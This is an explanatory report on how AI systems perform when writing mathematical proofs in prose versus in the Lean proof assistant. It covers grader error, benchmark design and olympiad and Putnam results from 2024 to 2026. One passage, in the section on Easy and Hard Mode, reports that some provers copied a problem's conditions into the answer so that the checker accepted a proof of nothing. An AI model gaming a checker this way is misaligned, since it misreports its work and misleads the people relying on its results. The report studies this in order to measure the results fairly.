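# The performance gap between formal and informal AI mathematical reasoning

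## Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement holds in every case it covers. For most of history, mathematicians have written proofs in prose, using ordinary sentences mixed with some notation. Their readers know the subject well enough to fill in what the author skips and decide whether to believe the argument. Since the late 1960s, authors have also been able to write proofs in a formal language, with a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, so that a program can check every step.

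AI systems now write both prose proofs and formal proofs, and a system that does well in one format may do badly in the other. This difference now matters in practice because AI companies publish proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and one obvious response is to demand formal proofs, which a machine can check.

People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples, but the important one for AI is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research and released in 2013. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

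### One small theorem in both formats

A prose proof that the square of an odd number is odd fits in two sentences. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. So n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd.

Here is the same theorem in Lean. The code is adapted from *Classic Proofs*, a tutorial that presents textbook proofs alongside their Lean counterparts. The original's last line is split into three here to show each step.

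```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : Odd (n ^ 2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The `import` line loads Mathlib, the community library of definitions and theorems. The next line states the theorem. It names the theorem, introduces an integer `n`, and assumes that `n` is odd, labeling this assumption `h` so that later lines can refer to it. The claim that `n ^ 2` is odd comes after the colon. The `:= by` after the claim means that a list of tactics follows.

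A tactic is a command that changes what remains to be proved. The *Tactic Proofs* chapter of Lean's official manual describes the proof state as an ordered list of goals, each with a claim and the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new goals. The proof here starts with one goal, `Odd (n ^ 2)`.

In Lean, "n is odd" is shorthand for "there is an integer k with n = 2k + 1", so `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h` unpacks the assumption into such a `k` and the fact `hk` that n = 2k + 1. The goal hasn't changed yet.

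To show that n² is odd, the author must give an integer m with n² = 2m + 1. The line `use 2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k` provides that integer, and the goal becomes the equation n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

`rw [hk]` rewrites n as 2k + 1, which leaves the goal (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Then `ring`, a tactic for routine algebra, confirms that the two sides are the same polynomial, and the proof is complete because no goals remain.

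If the author had mistakenly written `2 * k ^ 2 + k` in the `use` line, the left side would contain 4k and the right side only 2k, so `ring` would fail and Lean would return an error. In a prose proof, the same mistake can go unnoticed until someone multiplies out the bracket.

The two versions are about the same length here, which is unusual. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) stress that even very rigorous prose omits a large amount of logical detail that a formal version must contain. De Moura gives a small example in his slides *Lean*. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, was formalizing one of his own papers when a tactic for inequalities failed to prove a step. The step needed n − 3 > 0, but Tao had assumed only n > 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper.

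### What the kernel accepts

Tactics are conveniences for the author. They build a proof term, a single expression in Lean's underlying logic that records the whole argument, and the kernel checks that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic.

The check relies on a correspondence between logic and programming. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type. The kernel rejects a term that doesn't have the theorem's type, much as a compiler can reject a program that supplies text where a number belongs.

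Because the kernel checks every proof, the tactics don't have to be trustworthy. A bug in a tactic can produce a confusing error message, but according to Lean's manual it does not threaten the soundness of the system. The author doesn't have to be trustworthy either. The kernel checks the lines in the same way whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote them, and whether or not the model had any good reason for writing them.

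Length is also much less of an obstacle in Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The article also says that the kernel has several versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

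When Lean accepts a proof, this means only that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. No kernel can check the statement's fidelity, which is whether it expresses what its author meant.

### Mathlib, axioms and `sorry`

Almost nobody writes Lean proofs from scratch. Volunteers began the Mathlib library in 2017, and by May 2025 it held over 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. The definition of `Odd` and the `ring` tactic both come from it. *Classic Proofs* shows how much work the library can save. Its Lean proof that √2 is irrational is just the name of a Mathlib theorem stating this result. Mathlib helps less in fields where it lacks the definitions, because an author has to write them before stating the theorem.

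The library is built on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty. The third makes related objects equal once they have been grouped into classes, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

Authors can also declare their own axioms, which is risky. *Axioms*, another chapter of the Lean manual, declares a false statement as an axiom and then derives 2 = 5 in one line. The kernel accepts the proof because 2 = 5 follows from that axiom.

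The placeholder `sorry` works through the same mechanism. An author writes it where a proof should go, and Lean gives a warning but treats the gap as filled. The Zuse Institute Berlin's tutorial *tech getting started* (2024) uses it to state that the sum of two even numbers is even before explaining how to prove it. People lay out large projects by putting a `sorry` at each unproved step for someone else to replace. They also use it to state unsolved problems, such as the open conjectures in Google DeepMind's Lean repository.

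`sorry` uses an axiom that can prove anything, so a theorem that relies on it has not been proved. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel accepts it, unless the theorem's own proof contains `sorry`. The marks still appear if the `sorry` is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. To catch this, the Lean manual recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For a finished proof in ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms.

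### Checking a proof and finding one

The kernel checks a proof by applying fixed rules to a finite piece of text, which takes no judgement. Finding that text does take judgement, because the author has to choose among many tactics at every goal. Some tactics can take any relevant theorem in Mathlib as an argument, and others, like `use`, need an expression that the author has to come up with.

A beginner's question on the Lean community's chat forum gives a simple example of the difference. In *Odd and even numbers without witness*, Josephson (2024) asked how to prove that 7 is odd without telling Lean that the number to use is 3. A program could find 3 by trying 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, but trying numbers would never prove the theorem about squares, which needs the formula 2k² + 2k. Checking that formula takes a line of algebra, no matter who found it or how long the search took.

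Often the mathematical idea already exists in prose and only the Lean version is missing. In autoformalization, an AI system translates a prose statement or proof into a formal language. According to Asperti and colleagues, this is hard because the translator has to reconstruct steps the author left implicit, work out what ambiguous phrases refer to, and choose among several plausible formal versions of the same argument. They considered the task far from solved in January 2026. By October the mathematician Thomas Hales was calling it "a practical reality", The Indian Express reports. Hales can compare it with formalizing his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That took about 20 work-years, mostly before AI could help. His example of the change was presumably on the scale of Anthropic's September announcement that Claude had formalized Fermat's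 Last Theorem in 11 days, so autoformalization may still be practical only for a large AI company.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a system can make many attempts and keep any that pass. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark that turns individual steps of prose solutions into Lean theorems, allows eight candidate proofs per theorem and reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass@8.

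A pass@k score depends heavily on k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 10%, eight attempts give about 57%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misses the key idea once will often miss it again, so the gain tends to be smaller, but pass@8 and pass@1 scores are still not comparable. Pass@8 is also more useful in Lean than in prose, because Lean can check which of the eight proofs works, while somebody has to read the prose proofs to find out.

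### How people grade prose proofs

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, markers give each solution from 0 to 7 points. A complete proof earns 7, a nearly complete one might lose a point, and a useful first step might earn one or two. Lean has no such scale, and a formal proof containing even one `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, is unfinished however good the rest is.

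Expert referees review research papers before publication. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that journal papers are judged on whether they are correct and whether they are interesting, and that Lean cannot help judge interest. Checking correctness can be more work than referees can manage. After years of work, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, so he turned to a proof assistant.

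AI has made the problem worse. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI kept it private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Nobody can say whether the proof is correct until the committee and then outsiders have worked through it.

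Researchers need verdicts on thousands of proofs for benchmarks. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. The judges accepted 43% of them, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), which discusses the use of AI in mathematical research. Human grading at this scale is expensive. A cheaper alternative is a model grader, a second language model that reads the proof and gives a verdict or a mark. *The Open Proof Corpus* also measures how accurately various models grade proofs. Model graders make mistakes, and a lenient one raises the score of every system it marks, so a prose result means little unless the reader knows who or what graded the proofs.

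Many well-known mathematics benchmarks avoid the difficulty of checking proofs by checking only the final answer, which is much weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning than a correct proof. For example, the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. Someone could find that answer by checking the squares 1, 9, 25 and 49, without proving that it holds for every odd number.

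*The Open Proof Corpus* measured how often this happens by having people judge models' proofs for problems on which the models had reached the right final answer. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, requiring a valid proof lowered the score by only about 8%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer scores, but the three models differed significantly in how many of their proofs were valid. These models date from the first half of 2025, and the size of the drop has surely changed since, but the reason for keeping the two kinds of score separate still applies.

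### The question for a developer

A regulator, or a company's own safety policy, could require AI systems to deliver their mathematics as formal proofs. If systems solve fewer problems in Lean than in prose, the developer would then have to give up results that its system could have reached in prose, or spend extra computing and time getting them into Lean. This loss is a capability tax. There was good reason to expect one in June 2025. *The Open Proof Corpus* compared the two formats that month on problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, and the best prose model clearly beat the formal baseline.

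If systems do at least as well in Lean as in prose, the requirement may have no downside. In 2024, AlphaProof, which writes Lean, helped Google DeepMind come within a point of an Olympiad gold medal, and Alpöge released his proof in Lean because no human could have checked it in prose. The requirement might even boost a developer's capabilities, since a system that can test its own attempts can discard the wrong ones. But equal scores alone wouldn't show that the requirement has no downside. The Lean proofs might take many times the computing power, and a rule about AI output could apply well beyond mathematics, including in fields with no library like Mathlib to build on.

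## How to measure the gap fairly

### Four outcomes for each problem

Suppose a developer gives one system 100 problems twice, first asking for prose proofs and then for Lean proofs. Each problem falls into one of four groups, shown here with invented numbers:

| | Solved in Lean | Not solved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in prose** | 20 | 30 |
| **Not solved in prose** | 25 | 25 |

The system solves 50% of the problems in prose and 45% in Lean, so its formal-informal gap, the prose score minus the formal score, is 5 points. The 20 problems it solves both ways cancel out, which leaves the 30 solved only in prose minus the 25 solved only in Lean.

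The conversion rate is the share of problems solved in prose that the system also solves in Lean. Here it is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Another system might solve 45 problems in both formats, 5 only in prose and none only in Lean. It would have the same 5-point gap but a conversion rate of 90%. A developer who wanted Lean versions of results already found in prose would get nearly all of them from the second system and fewer than half from the first.

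Overall scores are not enough to distinguish these systems. Scores of 50% and 45% are consistent with any conversion rate from 0 to 90%, so calculating the rate requires the results for each problem.

### What to hold fixed

The formal and informal scores should come from the same model. The best prose model and the best Lean prover are often different models, and some specialised provers write little except Lean. Comparing them measures the state of the field in each format, not what one developer would lose by switching its own system to Lean.

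The formal and informal tests should also use the same problems, and it matters who chose them and how. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 graduate-level problems that people could both state and prove with Mathlib as it stood. This makes sense for a Lean benchmark, since including impossible problems would not help test a model. But a gap measured on these problems leaves out the fields that Mathlib covers least, where the gap is probably largest.

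Even within Lean, a score depends heavily on how the model may use its attempts. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 50 problems from each of two benchmarks. Each model ran twice, once with 32 independent attempts per problem and once with a single attempt followed by up to 31 revisions, each made after seeing Lean's error messages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 20 points higher with revisions on miniF2F, a set of contest-style problems, but 24 points lower on miniCTX, where theorems depend on definitions supplied just before them. Each problem is worth 2 points in samples this small, so some of this difference is surely noise, but swings this large would hide a 5-point gap.

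A model given 32 attempts can also end up trying far fewer than 32 different proofs. Two of the provers that Klingner and colleagues tested gained nothing from extra independent attempts, probably because a randomness setting hadn't taken effect and the models kept writing much the same proof. The study also capped each response at 16,384 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some models ran past the cap and returned nothing, which counted as a failure. Using the same cap for both formats could lower Lean scores more than informal ones, because formal proofs tend to be longer.

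For a developer, the best comparison probably gives each system the same amount of money per problem and has it submit one final proof in each format. When working in Lean, the system could spend some of its budget on compiling drafts, and when working in prose, it could spend some on having a model review them. Ravi and colleagues ran the Lean half of such a test. Their models had up to 40 turns to search Mathlib and run Lean code before submitting a proof. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of the problems at an average cost of $1.34 each.

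Every model also received the problem in both prose and Lean. A model given only the prose has to translate the problem into Lean before proving it, and may prove a mistranslated statement. Supplying the Lean statement prevents this, so the score measures proving alone, though a rule about AI output would usually require the translation as well.

### Easy Mode and Hard Mode

A formal statement can also give away the answer. Many contest problems ask for a number or a set, but a Lean theorem has to claim something definite, so formalizers often write the answer into the theorem. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) calls this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the system must find the answer itself and then prove it.

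One of their examples is an Olympiad problem from 1962, which asks for all real x satisfying an inequality. These are simplified versions of the two statements:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- Easy Mode: the theorem contains the answer
theorem easy (x : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x) (h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1)
    (h₂ : 1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)) :
    -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8 := by
  sorry

-- Hard Mode: the system must also fill in the answer
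noncomputable abbrev answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem hard :
    {x : ℝ | 0 ≤ 3 - x ∧ 0 ≤ x + 1 ∧
      1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The Easy Mode theorem includes the endpoint 1 − √31/8, which a contestant would have to find. It also only requires proving that every solution lies in the interval, not that every number in the interval is a solution.

Hard Mode has its own loophole. A system could define `answer` as the set of all x that satisfy the inequality. The theorem would then be true by definition, and the kernel would accept it even though the system hadn't solved the problem. Liu and colleagues often saw provers copy the problem's conditions in this way and removed such proofs by hand.

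Their own system splits the work between two models. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model, solves the problem in prose and reviews its solution. It then puts its answer into the Lean statement, which turns Hard Mode into Easy Mode. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover, then gets 32 attempts at the proof. The table gives the number of problems solved, with problems that ask only for a proof left in their original form:

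| Benchmark | Problems | Easy Mode | Hard Mode, prover alone | Hard Mode, answer found in prose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 23 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| FIMO | 149 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The miniF2F row shows how much an Easy Mode score can overstate a prover's ability. The prover solved 215 problems when given the answer and 57 without it. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of training on Hard Mode statements. They also corrected about 15 errors in the benchmark when they rewrote it, so the two versions differ slightly. When the prose model supplied answers, the score recovered most of the drop, so the prover could do most of these proofs and struggled mainly with finding the answer inside Lean.

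On PutnamBench, 340 of the problems ask for an answer. The prose model got 293 of them right, and the full system proved 19 in Lean. The system can only prove a problem after finding its answer, so no problem belongs in the "only in Lean" group:

| | Proved in Lean | Not proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer in prose** | 19 | 274 |
| **Wrong answer in prose** | 0 | 47 |

This gives a gap of 81 points and a conversion rate of 6%. Both figures make Lean look worse than it should, because the prose model only needed the right final answer while the prover needed a complete proof. They also come from only one open prover, which was given 32 attempts. Liu and colleagues mention that another prover, Seed-Prover, had already solved over half of PutnamBench.

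A fair test uses the same question in both formats. Either the model should have to find the answer in both, or both problem statements should include it ("show that the solutions are exactly…"). The prose run should then be scored on its proofs.

### Correcting the prose score

When a model grades the prose proofs, its mistakes change the gap. If a grader accepts some wrong proofs and rejects some right ones, the measured pass rate m differs from the true share of right proofs, p. Let fp be the share of wrong proofs that the grader accepts and fn the share of right proofs that it rejects. The proofs it passes are the right ones it didn't reject plus the wrong ones it let through:

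m = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − fp) / (1 − fp − fn)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and people have long used it to correct for errors in medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

Suppose a grader passes 50% of a system's prose proofs, accepts 20% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of right ones. Then the share of proofs that are right is p = (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.40. If 40 of 100 proofs are right, the grader passes 38 of them and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, which matches the 50% pass rate. If the same system scores 35% in Lean, the gap looks like 15 points but is 5.

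Correcting for grader error can also raise a score. Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when p is below fp / (fp + fn) and too low when p is above it. The threshold in this example is 80%. A system that gets 95% of its proofs right would score only about 91%, because the grader has few wrong proofs to let through and many right ones to reject. As models get better at prose, grader error may start to make the gap look smaller rather than larger.

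### Measured error rates

The 20% and 5% above are invented, but researchers have measured real ones. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, ran three inexpensive graders on 1,000 Olympiad proofs that experts had already marked. He counted a mark of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a pass, which made 341 proofs right and 659 wrong. The last two columns below apply the correction to a measured score of 50% and a Lean score of 35%:

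| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Corrected prose score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% | 33% | −2 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% | 45% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% | 56% | 21 points |
| Pass only if all three accept | 7% | 22% | 61% | 26 points |

The same raw score of 50% could therefore mean that the system does slightly better in Lean or far better in prose.

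A grader's error rates on one set of proofs may not hold for another. When Grayzel ran the same graders with the same prompt on a second benchmark, Gemma accepted only 8% of wrong proofs and rejected 15% of right ones. With those rates, the corrected score in Gemma's row would be 54% instead of 33%.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger graders on 888 university-level proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the wrong proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. Putting Opus's rates into the formula with a measured score of 50% gives an impossible negative number of right proofs. Kong and colleagues had picked proofs on which an automatic checker kept changing its verdict, so a grader will make more mistakes on them than on a typical batch. Graders in Grayzel's study also had a reference solution.

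A safer method is to estimate fp and fn from a sample of the tested proofs that experts have graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one sample for several models assumes the LLM grader has the same fp and fn for each model's proofs. If the prose and Lean scores come from one system, sampling that system's own prose proofs avoids this assumption.

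The expert-graded sample has to be large, though. In the worked example, suppose experts grade 100 correct proofs and 100 incorrect ones, and the model grades so many that sampling error in the raw score is negligible. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 46% for the true prose score. The Lean score of 35% lies inside that interval, so 200 expert gradings wouldn't be enough to show that the 5-point gap exists.

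When there are few problems, people can read every solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that for the six-problem 2026 US olympiad, the team behind the evaluation platform MathArena used a jury of three models and then reviewed every solution by hand.

A model grader's marks can correlate highly with human marks and still give the wrong gap. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model grader's average marks for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' averages on its two sets of problems. Such a grader can rank models well, but a grader that gave every model ten points too many would have a perfect correlation, and every gap calculated from its marks would be ten points too large.

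Expert marks vary too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. The annotators gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people and models is about how incomplete a proof can be and still pass. Of the 45 wrong proofs that all three of Grayzel's graders accepted, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5, so they were substantial attempts with gaps.

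Counting only proofs marked 7 as solved would bring the prose standard closer to Lean's, because Lean would reject a proof marked 6 until someone repaired it.

Evidence on research-level proofs is thinner. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs a model grader had accepted, depending on the model. The experts reviewed only 44 proofs and none that the grader had rejected, so fn is unknown. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a grader that checks each step separately, which caught all 10 wrong proofs in a test and accepted 8 of 11 right ones. A grader that misses a quarter of wrong proofs would still catch all 10 about one time in 18.

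## Olympiad and Putnam results in both formats, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics contests are useful for comparing proofs in prose and in Lean because the problems are new each year, so a system that attempts them right away can't have seen the solutions in training. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, split over two sessions of four and a half hours each, for a maximum of 42 points. The Putnam has 12 problems, split over two sessions of three hours each.

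### IMO 2024

The first strong AI result at the IMO came mostly from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. The gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached (Google DeepMind, 2024).

The systems had far more time than the students. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, a July 2026 AFP report in The Standard, gives their time as two to three days. AlphaProof also needed people to translate the problems into Lean. But it had to find the answers itself, according to a Google DeepMind passage that a participant quotes in the discussion under Myers's *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025), a post on the Lean community's forum. Its result is therefore a Hard Mode result, while most Lean benchmark scores from those years come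 from Easy Mode.

Prose models were behind at first. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) credits the first competitive AI results at the IMO to formal methods and symbolic engines, and dates the first gold-level prose results to 2025.

### IMO 2025

A year later, prose models had become faster than Lean provers, though the best systems in each format solved the same number of problems. An experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems in prose and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. Former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), while the IMO's own coordinators, who also settle the students' marks, graded and certified Google's results (Google DeepMind, 2025). Both models kept to the four-and-a-half-hour sessions; The Express Tribune's *Google,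 OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) also reports this for Google.

The start-up Harmonic posted its system Aristotle's Lean proofs of five problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four in Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reports that someone had to rewrite the questions for these systems, which then took days to solve them.

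Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) mentions a single combinatorics problem from IMO 2025 that AI systems left unsolved, so Aristotle and the two prose models must have solved the same five problems. If one system had produced both sets of results, its formal-informal gap on this exam would be zero and its conversion rate 100%. But the proofs came from different companies' systems, and the Lean proofs took days.

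OpenAI could have provided a more direct comparison. In a post quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the IMO had emailed the company roughly two months earlier about taking part in a Lean version of the contest. Brown said OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

The Lean results are also hard to compare. Myers published his own Lean versions of the six problems and argued that companies reporting Lean results should use a shared set of statements, publicly agreed beforehand. The wording can greatly affect a problem's difficulty. All five problems outside geometry asked contestants to determine something, so a statement that included the answer would have removed part of the work. Another participant wondered whether Problem 1, which is about lines in the plane, would be easier for a prover if restated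 with whole numbers.

Prose grading also had problems. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that no formal rules governed AI participation in 2025, and that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Students' marks come from a slower process, with confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators and team leaders. Scientific American reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. The 35 points are probably about right, since many people have read the published solutions, but the certification covered only the proofs.

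The scores for prose solutions also depended heavily on the procedure used to run the model. MathArena tested publicly available models on the same problems, and they did far worse than the two companies' unreleased ones. But Moshkov and colleagues cite work by Huang and Yang showing that public models could also reach gold level if they repeatedly checked and revised their solutions.

### Putnam 2025

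The start-up Axiom Math ran its Lean prover, AxiomProver, on the 2025 Putnam problems, which an official proctor supplied after each session had begun. Axiom reports that the system had proved eight of the 12 by the end of the exam, at 4 p.m. Pacific time on 6 December. It proved the other four over the following days.

The published timings don't quite fit this account. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists B1 and B5, both from the second session, as solved during the contest, but gives times of 270 and 354 minutes for them, though the session lasts only 180. It lists B4 as solved after the contest but gives a time of 112 minutes. The times therefore can't all be measured from the start of the session. They might be totals for work that ran in parallel, or cover only the final successful run, but Axiom doesn't explain them. The score of 12 out of 12 is solid because the proofs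 are public and anyone can recheck them, but the claim that eight were finished in time depends on Axiom's own report.

The problems AxiomProver solved late were late for different reasons. A5 is to find which patterns of rises and falls the largest number of permutations share. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver found the same natural argument, which takes a couple of paragraphs in prose, but writing it in Lean took the system 518 minutes. Nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians failed to solve A6, including one who had the right idea but couldn't finish. A system writing in prose might well have been late with A6 too, so Lean may not account for all four problems AxiomProver missed during the contest.

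A prose score from a comparable model on the same exam would help separate the two causes. Moshkov and colleagues mention Nomos, a prose system that generates many solutions in parallel, scores them and merges the best. They describe its Putnam 2025 results as among the top ones but give no score, so the gap between Nomos and AxiomProver can't be calculated from their account.

### IMO 2026

At least three companies had IMO graders mark their systems' solutions at the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, according to the companies and press reports. Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu announced full marks, which seven of the 666 students also achieved. NVIDIA announced 30 points, one above the gold threshold.

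NVIDIA's result is the best documented. Its system used versions of the company's Nemotron model and worked entirely in prose, without a proof assistant or other tools, within the contest's sessions. Moshkov and colleagues report that four of its solutions earned full marks, while those to Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each. The system's own graders had estimated a total of about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that scored the proofs afterwards. Both estimates were too high, entirely because of Problems 3 and 6. A Lean prover that failed to solve these two problems would have had no finished proof for either, and its developer would have known this before the results came out.

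NVIDIA let the search continue past the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, it found a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians graded 4 out of 7. Prose systems can therefore also gain from extra time, so it is unfair to compare a Lean prover's score after several days with a prose system's score after four and a half hours.

Xiaohongshu calls its entry, dots-note-3.0, a large language model. The contest's graders marked its answers out of 7 on each problem, so it presumably wrote them in prose. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), the company says that people could not give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions. The newspaper also reports that neither Chinese company had published enough to compare computing power or number of attempts.

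Huawei's entry, Celia, is harder to classify. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes an agent built for contests that converts each problem into a formal representation and can call on tools for symbolic calculation and geometry. 钟 doesn't say whether the final solutions were in prose or Lean, and a system that uses formal tools internally can still submit prose.

The Standard reports that both Chinese companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. The scores come from the companies' own announcements, so the official grading is best treated as a claim.

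Other perfect scores had weaker grading. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. Claude Opus 4.8 had accepted most of the wrong proofs in Kong and colleagues' deliberately difficult set, so full marks from a Claude grader aren't strong evidence that the proofs were correct.

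Axiom's score is the most interesting of the four because AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, which can check them without Das's graders. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) cites the company's public repository, *AxiomProver at IMO 2026*. If the repository contains faithful Lean proofs of all six problems, AxiomProver matched the best official score without relying on lenient grading.

In *Magenta*, Leang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) report that their system solved all six IMO problems starting from the prose statements. One model solves the problem in prose, another writes the Lean statement, a third proves it in Lean, and a judge model checks that the statement matches the original. No person translates the problem into Lean, an important change from 2024.

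This result was unofficial. The paper appeared two months after the contest, when other solutions were already online. Because their models might have seen answers before, Leang and colleagues also tested the system on reworded problems. They call the result a "soft certificate" because the kernel checks the Lean proof, but only a model checks that it proves the right statement.

The table puts the main results together. "Unclear" means that the published accounts discussed here don't settle the point.

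| Contest | System | Format | Solved | Graded or checked by | Lean statements by | Contest time kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean, plus a geometry system | 4 of 6 | Lean, for AlphaProof | People | No, 2–3 days |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's model | Prose | 5 of 6 | Former medallists | None needed | Yes |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 5 of 6 | IMO coordinators | None needed | Yes |
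| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 | Lean | Unclear | No, days |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | Lean | 4 of 6 | Lean | Unclear | No, days |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | Lean | 8 of 12, then all 12 | Lean | Unclear | For 8, by Axiom's account |
| IMO 2026 | Celia | Unclear | 6 of 6 | IMO graders, reportedly | Unclear | A set limit |
| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Probably prose | 6 of 6 | IMO graders, by Xiaohongshu's account | None needed | A set limit |
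| IMO 2026 | Nemotron | Prose | 4 of 6 | IMO graders | None needed | Yes |
| IMO 2026 | Magenta | Lean, from prose statements | 6 of 6 | Lean, with a judge model for the statements | The system | Not a contest entry |

### Geometry and combinatorics

Google DeepMind used a separate system for geometry in 2024, and Axiom's team didn't expect AxiomProver to solve Putnam problem B1 without a geometry engine. In that problem, every point of the plane is coloured red or green under a condition about the centres of circles, and the task is to prove that all the points have the same colour. According to Axiom, AxiomProver proved this during the contest, but Axiom's mathematicians could follow the argument only after drawing a diagram.

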